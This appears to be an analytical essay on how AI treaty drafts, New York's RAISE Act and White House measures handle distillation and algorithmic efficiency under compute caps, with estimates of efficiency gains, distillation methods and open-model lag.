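Under both drafts, a Research Controls division would sort restricted research into controlled and banned, but neither draft gives it a test for deciding which is which. The division could also alter the categories as AI changes. If a delay would be dangerous, the Director-General could change the boundaries of restricted research at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days without approval from the Executive Council.

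In the website draft, that council has 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. If they cannot agree on a change within 24 hours, a majority decides. In the November draft, the council starts with only the United States and China, and each has a veto.

This matters for distillation because distillation currently helps followers more than leaders. If American officials wanted to add it to the banned list, they would need eight votes under the website draft, assuming all members were present. Under the November draft they would need the agreement of China, whose companies have been accused of distillation. A permissive text would therefore tend to stay permissive under the November draft, even if the treaty body's own tests showed that distilled models were becoming dangerous. But the two governments are more likely to sign a treaty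 if each can block any change to it.

### A compute treaty that leaves research alone

Another published draft treaty, also built around a compute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, defines "algorithmic improvement" broadly to include any advance in AI techniques that improves capabilities or reduces the compute, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI. In effect, the definition covers both research that raises the best achievable capability and research that helps more developers reach a given level. Better distillation would qualify because it lowers costs.

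But no article of the treaty uses the term. States would not have to restrict algorithmic improvement, or even report it. The drafters accept that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, so they call for a meeting at least once a year to review the cap, though states cannot keep lowering it indefinitely.

The same treaty is stricter on existing models than MIRI's drafts are. States could not let anyone transfer, possess or use a system above the cap, and anyone who developed or used a system between 10²¹ FLOP and the cap would have to follow safety regulations. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's models in monitored data centres. Anyone who obeyed the ban on possession would also lose the strongest teacher models, so the treaty might limit distillation without any rule about research. Enforcing the ban against weights that people have already downloaded would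 be extremely hard.

### New York's RAISE Act

Some governments have written about distillation directly. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act puts safety and transparency duties on large AI developers and does not restrict research. But the 2025 bill had to define which models those duties covered, and its drafters considered distillation in doing so.

In the bill's text on the New York State Senate website, a model counted as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. A model also counted if a developer made it by applying "knowledge distillation" to one of those models and spent more than $5 million on compute. The law could therefore cover a distilled model that cost a twentieth of the minimum for the original, however few operations its training took. This makes sense only if the drafters cared about what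 a cheap copy could do, since the copy would not have set a new record for capability.

The definition of distillation was fairly precise. It covered any supervised learning technique (training on examples with the right answers attached) that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities", according to the New York State Senate text. Each part of that leaves something out:

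- A teacher can also grade a student's attempts while the student learns by trial and error, which may not be supervised learning.
- A student can be as large as its teacher, or larger.
- A student can be much weaker than its teacher and still be dangerous, if the teacher is strong enough.
- The clause applied only to students of models that met the $100 million test themselves, so a student of a student was free.

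The bill also covered only "large developers", those that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A start-up that spent $10 million distilling somebody else's model would not have qualified. The distillation clause would mostly have applied to large labs that distilled their own models, and it would have stopped them from avoiding their duties by selling the smaller version. It would have done little to stop capabilities from spreading to new actors, the effect distillation is best known for.

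New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with a new one. Cooley reports that the new version follows California's law, drops both the distillation clause and the $100 million test, and applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A distilled model will then count as a frontier model only if it meets the compute threshold itself, which few distilled models would.

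### The White House and "adversarial" distillation

The federal government addressed distillation a month later, for a different reason. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, the office accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence about these campaigns with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable.

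Open Magazine's *White House Warns of Chinese 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns to Steal US AI Capabilities* reports that NSTM-4 recognises distillation as a legitimate way to make smaller models, and condemns only unauthorised extraction on a large scale. This is closer to a rule against theft than to a limit on research, because two companies could train identical student models on identical answers, with the same effect on N(L), and only the one without permission would be doing anything wrong under NSTM-4.

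The reasons behind it are still mostly about diffusion. Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, wrote that the foreign copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). So by the government's own account, these campaigns do not raise F. The government objects that they let foreign companies sell cheap products that look comparable on selected benchmarks. Kratsios added that they let those companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

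A treaty drafter would share the complaint about safeguards, since a copy that helps with a pathogen is more dangerous than a model that refuses. The commercial complaint is of no use in a treaty that China has to sign. If the copies look good mainly on benchmarks, N(L), the number of actors who can reach level L, has risen less than it appears.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April, would go further by requiring assessments of such attacks, creating a public list of those responsible and authorising sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). A later presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs defence and intelligence officials to work with willing companies to protect frontier models from theft or replication, The Next Web reports in *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster,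 protect models from China*. These measures also target particular actors and don't limit how far American labs can improve distillation.

American law has older rules that work this way. Scher and colleagues mention "deemed exports", under which an American organisation needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign national, because the law treats the sharing as an export. This limits who may learn something, but not who may discover it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is stricter. It lets the government order an inventor not to disclose, publish or even use an invention described in a patent application, and the government has issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. Such an order could hold back the frontier as well as diffusion, but only in a field where people apply for patents before they publish, and AI researchers often post a paper first.

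### What governments have agreed

As of October 2026, no public international agreement restricts AI research. The American measures on distillation are national, and they protect the lead of American companies rather than stopping them. New York and California impose similar duties on companies that train very large models, but those duties don't limit what the companies' researchers may study.

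This is far from what MIRI's drafts propose. The White House issued NSTM-4, which accused Chinese companies of theft, three weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Under the November draft, the same two governments would have inspectors in each other's data centres, and either could refuse to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP, including one that distilled its rival's model.

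## Why a general efficiency gain moves both quantities

Both of MIRI's drafts restrict research that makes training cheaper, though one covers any improvement and the other only dramatic ones. Drafters would want such a clause whether they aim to limit the best achievable capability or how many can reach a given level, because a better training method usually raises both F and N(L). Simple arithmetic shows why, and when a gain changes only one of them.

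### Effective compute

A method that cuts the compute needed for some capability tenfold lets a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP do what used to take 10²⁶. Researchers express this by crediting the developer with more "effective compute", which Epoch AI defines with a single multiplication:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

Efficiency is relative here. Today's methods count as 1, and a method that needs a tenth of the compute counts as 10.

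Suppose three actors can use 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP on a training run, and that level L takes 10²⁶ with today's methods. Only the leader can reach L, so N(L) is one. Then somebody publishes a method that makes every run ten times as efficient. The leader can now train at 10²⁷ effective FLOP, more than anyone could before, so F rises. The second actor can now train at 10²⁶, which is enough for L, so N(L) rises to two. The third can train at 10²⁵ and would need another tenfold gain to reach L.

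| Effective FLOP of a new model | No cap, today's methods | No cap, tenfold gain | Cap of 10²⁴, today's methods | Cap of 10²⁴, tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Second actor | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Third actor | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| **Best new model** | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| **Actors who can train to L** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into one capability scale. Its central estimate implies that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on this scale is 0.56 points, so the leader's gain in the example is roughly two-thirds of that gap.

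The access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues describe are two descriptions of the same change. A better method moves their whole curve of performance against spending both left (the access effect) and up (the performance effect). A method that helps everybody equally can't have one effect without the other.

The exception is a task with a ceiling on performance. A voice-controlled device that only has to recognise a fixed set of commands gets no more useful once it recognises them all. After the leaders reach the ceiling, a better method helps more actors catch up without raising the best capability. Nobody has found such a ceiling for general AI, which is what a treaty would cover.

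### What a compute cap changes

Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the leader and the second actor may use no more compute than the third. All three train at 10²⁴ effective FLOP with today's methods and at 10²⁵ after the tenfold gain, so the capped frontier rises tenfold. F does not change, because the leader still has the model it trained at 10²⁶ before the cap took effect. N(L) remains one for the same reason.

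A second tenfold gain takes permitted runs to 10²⁶. The second and third actors can then train models at L, so N(L) jumps from one to three. Any further improvement lets all three beat the leader's old model. Under the cap, everyone who can afford the permitted run reaches L at the same time, which in this example is just as F is about to rise. Without a cap, poorer actors would reach L one at a time while the leader moved further ahead.

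Under a cap, both definitions cover general efficiency research. A drafter worried about records has to stop it before the capped frontier passes the old record, and one worried about spread has to stop it before the capped frontier reaches L. Since L is at or below the old record, the second drafter may have to act sooner, but on the same research. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

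The cap also weakens one defence against misuse. A leading developer could use its stronger model to defend against weaker ones, and without a cap, Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to stay ahead as capabilities spread, because efficiency gains help them too and they keep spending more. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Under a cap, no new permitted model would be much stronger than the others, though defenders might still have more chips and so could run more copies.

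Cheaper chips are one of two kinds of progress that don't fit this pattern of agreement. Pilz and colleagues measure efficiency per dollar, so their effects include falling hardware prices, and the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years for the GPUs used in machine learning. Under a cap measured in FLOP, cheaper chips only save money for an actor who can already afford 10²⁴ FLOP, but they let an actor who could afford only 10²³ move up to the cap. They therefore raise N(L) for levels that permitted runs can reach, without changing the capped frontier.

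The other case is a method that its inventor keeps secret. If only the leader has the tenfold gain, the capped frontier still rises to 10²⁵, but the other two actors stay at 10²⁴. A rule meant to limit the best achievable capability would cover that work from the start. The drafters of a rule meant to limit how many actors reach a given level would have a reason to cover it only if they expected the method to leak, which is reasonable to expect.

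### How fast the required compute falls

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for the same performance. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who estimated it by fitting a statistical model to 103 transformers and 127 older language models. From 2012 to 2023, the gains multiply to a factor of about 22,000. The estimate covers only pre-training, a model's first large training run, so it leaves out most of what developers now do afterwards, such as training models to reason step by step.

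It also rests on the doubtful assumption that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. One of the paper's authors, writing for Epoch AI, has since called this "clearly false". He cites a critic who thinks the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the paper's range runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues used newer models and a different method. They assumed that capability follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training compute:

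capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this model, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that a single developer trained in the same way. Only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, and their average k was 0.168. The calculated b for the best models at each date rose by about 0.297 a year. A year's rise in b therefore lets a developer reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute, a reduction by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168).

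The estimate of k is the weak step because it depends on just twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, and the Llama 3.1 family gives a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50.

By the same figures, if developers had held training compute fixed, better methods and data would still have raised capability by roughly 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. With growing compute, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year. On these numbers, a compute cap that left research unrestricted would have removed a little under half of the progress.

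*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures a slightly different quantity, catch-up progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already achieved. Its author, Aaron Scher, distinguishes this from progress at the frontier. He scored models released between 2023 and 2025 on an index that averages ten common tests. For each of twelve score levels, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. The median fall in compute was 16-fold a year, and an average that gives more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was about 60-fold a year.

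A hundredfold gap, such as the one between a 10²⁶ model and a 10²⁴ cap, closes in log(100) / log(yearly efficiency factor) years.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in compute | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training runs, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | The best models over time, leaving out known distilled ones | 6× | 2.6 years |
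| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, median | The cheapest models to reach each level, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.7 years |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted average | The same | 60× | 1.1 years |

Many strong models are much closer to the cap than that. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could match them within the cap after about 15 to 18 months. If it improves 60-fold a year, that would take four or five months.

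The 60-fold figure is the least reliable because one score level, where the compute needed fell about 30,000-fold a year, raises it a great deal. The trend for that level starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. The drop came from a difference in how efficiently the two companies used compute, not from a much better training method discovered that week.

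Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, raised this problem in the comments on the post. He suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the results. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still thinks the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but he also considers threefold too low for catch-up. Scher predicted a 20-fold fall over the following year for one high score level, and Shah predicted about 13-fold, a small difference given how uncertain the data is.

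For example, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the second of which came out about seven and a half months after the first. The newer model took around 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly a tenth as much as the older one, and scored higher. The proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have forbidden the older model but allowed the newer one.

However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it costs more to run. Part of the apparent saving on training is therefore a cost shifted to use. Scher argues that this matters little for dangerous capabilities, because running a model is cheap compared with the budgets of many attackers. He cites a study in which AI systems wrote working software exploits for about $24 each. His argument is weaker for tasks that take a model weeks, and a treaty that monitors large clusters might detect some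 of those.

### Whether distillation inflates the catch-up figures

The 16-fold and 60-fold estimates include gains from distillation. Scher deliberately kept distilled models in his data because he expects developers to use existing models to train new ones whenever they can. Epoch AI notes that the usual way of counting compute makes these gains look larger, because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model.

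Ho and colleagues instead dropped distilled models from their main analysis. Putting them back lowered the estimate from about sixfold to about fivefold, which is well within the margin of error. This small change is not good evidence that distillation hardly matters, because putting the models back also changed the sample used to estimate k, and the main analysis follows the best models at each date, which are less likely to be distilled. Nobody outside the companies can reliably tell which models were distilled, either. Ho and colleagues think it possible, for instance, that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

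None of these estimates isolates the share that comes from distillation. The catch-up figures are still the right ones for N(L), because a follower trying to reach an old level can use every available method, including learning from a stronger model's answers. They are a worse guide to how fast F can rise, because the developer who holds the record has no stronger model to learn from. The capped frontier is probably an intermediate case. While permitted models are weaker than those from before the treaty, their developers can learn from the stronger models, so the capped frontier can rise at roughly the catch-up rate. It should slow as it approaches the old record.

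For this reason the effective-compute model doesn't work well for distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of a world where nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation there would cut the compute needed to match existing capabilities, but a student trained with the full 10²⁵ FLOP would not surpass them. Efficiency would rise for the followers but not for the leader, whereas the model uses one efficiency number for both.

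### Methods that help only at large scale

The three-actor example also assumes that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor, whatever the size of the run. That may be false for some of the most important methods. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

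Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They trained small models and changed one component at a time, such as how the weights are adjusted or how the model tracks word order. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than half. A modern design was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language model before the transformer, and not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate improvements, because the gains overlapped.

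They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to the typical compute budgets of 2017, the gap was about 77-fold, and for the budgets of 2023 the switch to transformers accounted for a 352-fold gain. The other improvement that depended on scale was corrected advice on how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training data, which gave a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, these two improvements make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

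These are big extrapolations. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the 2023 figure is for runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than ten thousand times as much compute. Few people have studied how to tune LSTMs at scale, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The work also stops at 2023 and includes no experiments on training data.

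If the finding holds, some research raises F much more than N(L). Suppose a new method gives a tenfold gain at 10²⁶ FLOP, a twofold gain at 10²⁵ and nothing at 10²⁴. The leader moves to 10²⁷ effective FLOP and sets a record. The second actor moves to 2 × 10²⁵, still well short of L, and the third doesn't move, so N(L) remains at one. A frontier-raising definition would restrict this research, but there would be little reason to restrict it under a diffusion-focused one. Gundlach and colleagues similarly conclude that past algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets much more than those with small ones. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they think a decade of better algorithms may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the roughly 32-fold gain from better chips over ten years.

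Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, this imaginary method would not help anyone who obeyed the treaty, so neither definition would need to cover it. But the cap protects only against methods that start to help above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a lower cap would protect against more methods. The transformer's 352-fold advantage applies to runs of about 1% of the proposed limit. If someone found a successor whose advantage also grew with scale, permitted runs would be big enough to benefit from much of it.

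Scale also affects whether anyone discovers such a method. An idea that needs a large run to show its value may look unremarkable in a small experiment. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed the literature and found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. But Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight chips is half the size of the largest cluster the MIRI drafts leave unmonitored. Both findings could be true if small improvements take little compute to find and the rare big ones take a lot. A cap would then slow the big ones by itself, and research restrictions would matter most for the more frequent small ones.

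Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute, including legal ones, to slow algorithmic progress considerably. They also show that measured progress can depend on growth in compute. Developers have increased their compute budgets about fourfold a year, so a modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears to grow by about 63% a year because each new model is bigger. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series of models has a constant twofold advantage. If compute stopped growing, the 63% yearly growth would stop too. Yearly estimates that assume a method helps equally at every scale, including those of Ho and colleagues, could therefore overstate how fast the capped frontier would rise. Ho and colleagues say they did not have enough data to test this assumption.

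The problem affects catch-up estimates less, since they compare real models that developers trained with small amounts of compute. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained below the cap and beat its predecessor, which used much more compute. Epoch AI adds that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, and suspects that better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

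*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Patel and Han, reports an experiment on the same question. They tested a change in model design, from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a much later open model. They also tested a change in data, from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to the far larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They say that a naive reading of their result would credit better data with most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. A filtered dataset is easy to share, and once it is online, anyone training a model from scratch can use it. Publishing one therefore raises both the capped frontier and N(L), as a general gain in algorithms would.

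Some methods might help small runs but not large ones. A technique that made training practical on gaming computers could give a hobbyist a tenfold gain while a data centre running at the cap gained nothing. N(L) would rise for modest levels, but F and the capped frontier would stay the same. The clause on consumer hardware in the website draft covers this kind of research, which a rule written only to prevent new records would not cover.

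## How distillation spreads a capability

Unlike a method that works only on gaming computers, distillation can raise N(L) for levels close to the frontier.

### The procedure

The developer first picks a teacher model and a student model. The teacher may be the developer's own largest model, an open model, or a closed one whose owner sells access. The student is usually smaller. Developers use distillation mainly in post-training, according to *The distillation panic*, an Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2. By then the student has already learned language and general knowledge from ordinary text.

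Next the developer gathers prompts and records the teacher's output. The most informative record is the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access through an API don't normally reveal these probabilities, so an outsider collects the written answers, along with the reasoning behind them if it is visible. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on, and finding good prompts is now often the hardest part.

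"Distillation" originally meant only training one model to match another's output probabilities. *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, explains that most people now use the word for any training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The lecture also shows how the datasets used for this have grown. Stanford Alpaca, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average answer therefore grew from about 200 tokens to more than 8,000, mostly because newer datasets include long chains of reasoning.

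The student then trains on the collection much as any language model trains on text, by predicting each next token of the teacher's answers. Finally, the developer tests the student on questions held back from training and compares its score with the teacher's and with its own score before training.

A small project can follow the same steps. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 Chinese and English examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Standard. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is reusing the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

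### The classic loss

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's prediction is from its target, and training adjusts the model's weights to make it smaller. In ordinary training, the target is the token that came next in some text. If the text is "She poured a cup of coffee", the model should put all its probability on "coffee" after "She poured a cup of", and every other word counts as equally wrong.

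Classic distillation replaces that target with the teacher's probabilities. A language model first gives each candidate token a raw score z, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(a) = e^(z_a / τ) / Σ_b e^(z_b / τ)

The sum runs over all the candidates, and τ is the temperature. Suppose the teacher scores "tea" at 4, "coffee" at 2 and "soup" at 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The higher temperature makes it easier for the student to learn the teacher's probabilities for the less likely words. Here it learns that coffee is a sensible alternative to tea and soup is a less sensible one, which it could not learn from a single real sentence.

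The loss compares the teacher's probabilities p_T with the student's p_S, both at the same temperature:

distillation loss = −τ² × Σ_a p_T(a) × ln p_S(a)

The factor τ² keeps the training signal at roughly the same strength when the temperature changes. Developers can also mix in ordinary training:

total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × distillation loss

λ sets how much the student learns from the teacher, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (only from the teacher). In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, an extensive controlled study from Apple, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best students with a temperature of 1, and using the teacher alone worked about as well as the best mixture. They note that researchers don't agree on why distillation works. One explanation is that the teacher's probabilities carry extra information about wrong answers, and another is that they are a less noisy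 target than real text.

An outsider who has only the teacher's written answers cannot calculate this loss. The student then trains with the ordinary loss on the teacher's text, which shows the word the teacher chose but not how likely the alternatives were, so the student needs more examples to learn the same thing.

### Teachers that correct and teachers that judge

In both versions so far, the student trains on text that it didn't write. When it answers a question on its own, it makes mistakes that the teacher's examples never contained, and it hasn't been trained to recover from them.

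On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the attempt. For each token the student writes, the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares the method with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole attempt, whereas the teacher gives feedback on every token. However, the usual objective pushes the student to imitate the teacher even where the teacher is wrong. The method also normally requires the teacher's probabilities, so it suits a developer who holds the teacher's weights better than one who rents access.

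A teacher can also grade a student's attempts at a task against a list of criteria, and the student learns to produce answers that earn high grades. An outsider can do this through an API, since a grade is ordinary text. But Lambert thinks the strongest models are too expensive to use this way at scale, and that grades from a model are a messy signal.

### Why imitation leaves F where it is

The distillation loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Once they match, training stops changing the student, even if the teacher is wrong. If the teacher assigns a 60% probability to a false answer, the loss penalises a student that assigns it less.

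Busbridge and colleagues measured how close students get. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and scored each by its cross-entropy, the average ordinary loss on text that the model hasn't seen. Lower is better. Their results fit a formula that can be summarised as:

student's cross-entropy = teacher's cross-entropy + shortfall

The student's shortfall against the teacher shrinks as the student gets larger and trains on more tokens, and it would disappear with unlimited size and training tokens. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own score.

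This is why ordinary imitation leaves F unchanged, however many people train a student. Some students in the experiments did beat their teachers, and the argument is weaker for students that also learn from real data or from a judge. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave their own country's developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. In the experiments, improving the teacher eventually made students of a fixed size worse, because the stronger teacher's behaviour became too hard for them to model. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. Similarly, Lambert reports that in practice two open projects that publish their training data have struggled to switch to the strongest available teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often teaches best. A company that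 withholds only its best model may therefore slow distillation less than one might expect.

### What a student costs

How much compute distillation saves depends on whether a teacher already exists. A simplified version of Busbridge and colleagues' formula divides the compute for distillation into three parts. The table applies the formula to a student with 1 billion weights, distilled on 20 billion tokens, and a teacher with 10 billion weights, trained on 200 billion tokens.

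| Cost | FLOP | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × student's weights × distillation tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Running the teacher to get its probabilities | 2 × teacher's weights × distillation tokens | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Training the teacher | 6 × teacher's weights × teacher's tokens | 1.2 × 10²² |

If the teacher already exists, the follower needs about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 4% of the compute used to train the teacher. If it doesn't, the follower must also supply the compute to train the teacher.

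Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation with an existing teacher beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training does at least as well. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training is always better. Distillation therefore helps people who can use a teacher that someone else has trained, and companies that want a large model anyway and a family of small ones as well.

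These experiments cover only pre-training on one collection of English web text, with fairly small models. Cross-entropy is also a poor measure of whether a model can write an exploit or solve a physics problem. In earlier work, distillation in pre-training gave better models than ordinary training for Google's Gemma family and Apple's own models, but worse ones in another study that Busbridge and colleagues cite.

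### How close the students get

DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, is a good test because its developers distilled it into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the distilled models' scores on AIME (an American school mathematics competition), MATH (a large set of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The last column is a rough estimate of the compute needed to train each model once on the examples from R1. The training set had about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total.

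| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA | FLOP for one pass over R1's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | – |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

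Active weights are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has many more weights in total, so it needs far more memory than the largest student.

Every student scored below the teacher, as the argument about imitation predicts. One pass of the extra training for the largest student takes about a five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into R1, and 16 H100 chips could do it in about half a day. A run that small is far below the reporting threshold in MIRI's drafts. But the students depended on Alibaba's earlier and much larger pre-training runs, so a follower needs a good open base model as well as a teacher.

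How much of its teacher's capability a student keeps depends heavily on the test. The smallest student keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. A drafter who sets L by a mathematics test would conclude that the capability can now run on a phone, while one who sets it by a test of scientific knowledge would not. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

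There is less evidence on broader ability. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer weights than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. On other tests the mini models do considerably worse, especially at recalling facts. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, and that this is not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

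Distillation adds some API customers to N(L). API access alone does not count, but a customer who collects enough of a model's answers and trains a student on them keeps that student whatever the developer does next. That customer therefore counts towards N(L) for levels somewhat below the teacher's.

### How far open models lag

Open models give the clearest measure of how fast capabilities spread. Anyone with enough chips can run an open model, so N(L) stays small for roughly as long as the lag between the first closed model at level L and the first open one.

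Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general capability. It found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous figure was three months and 7 points. Both lags are short compared with the decades a halt might have to last.

The lag on dangerous skills can differ from the general lag. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models on hacking for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, the better one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours, it got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months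 earlier. In 2025, AISI's internal tests had put the gap at 6 to 10 months.

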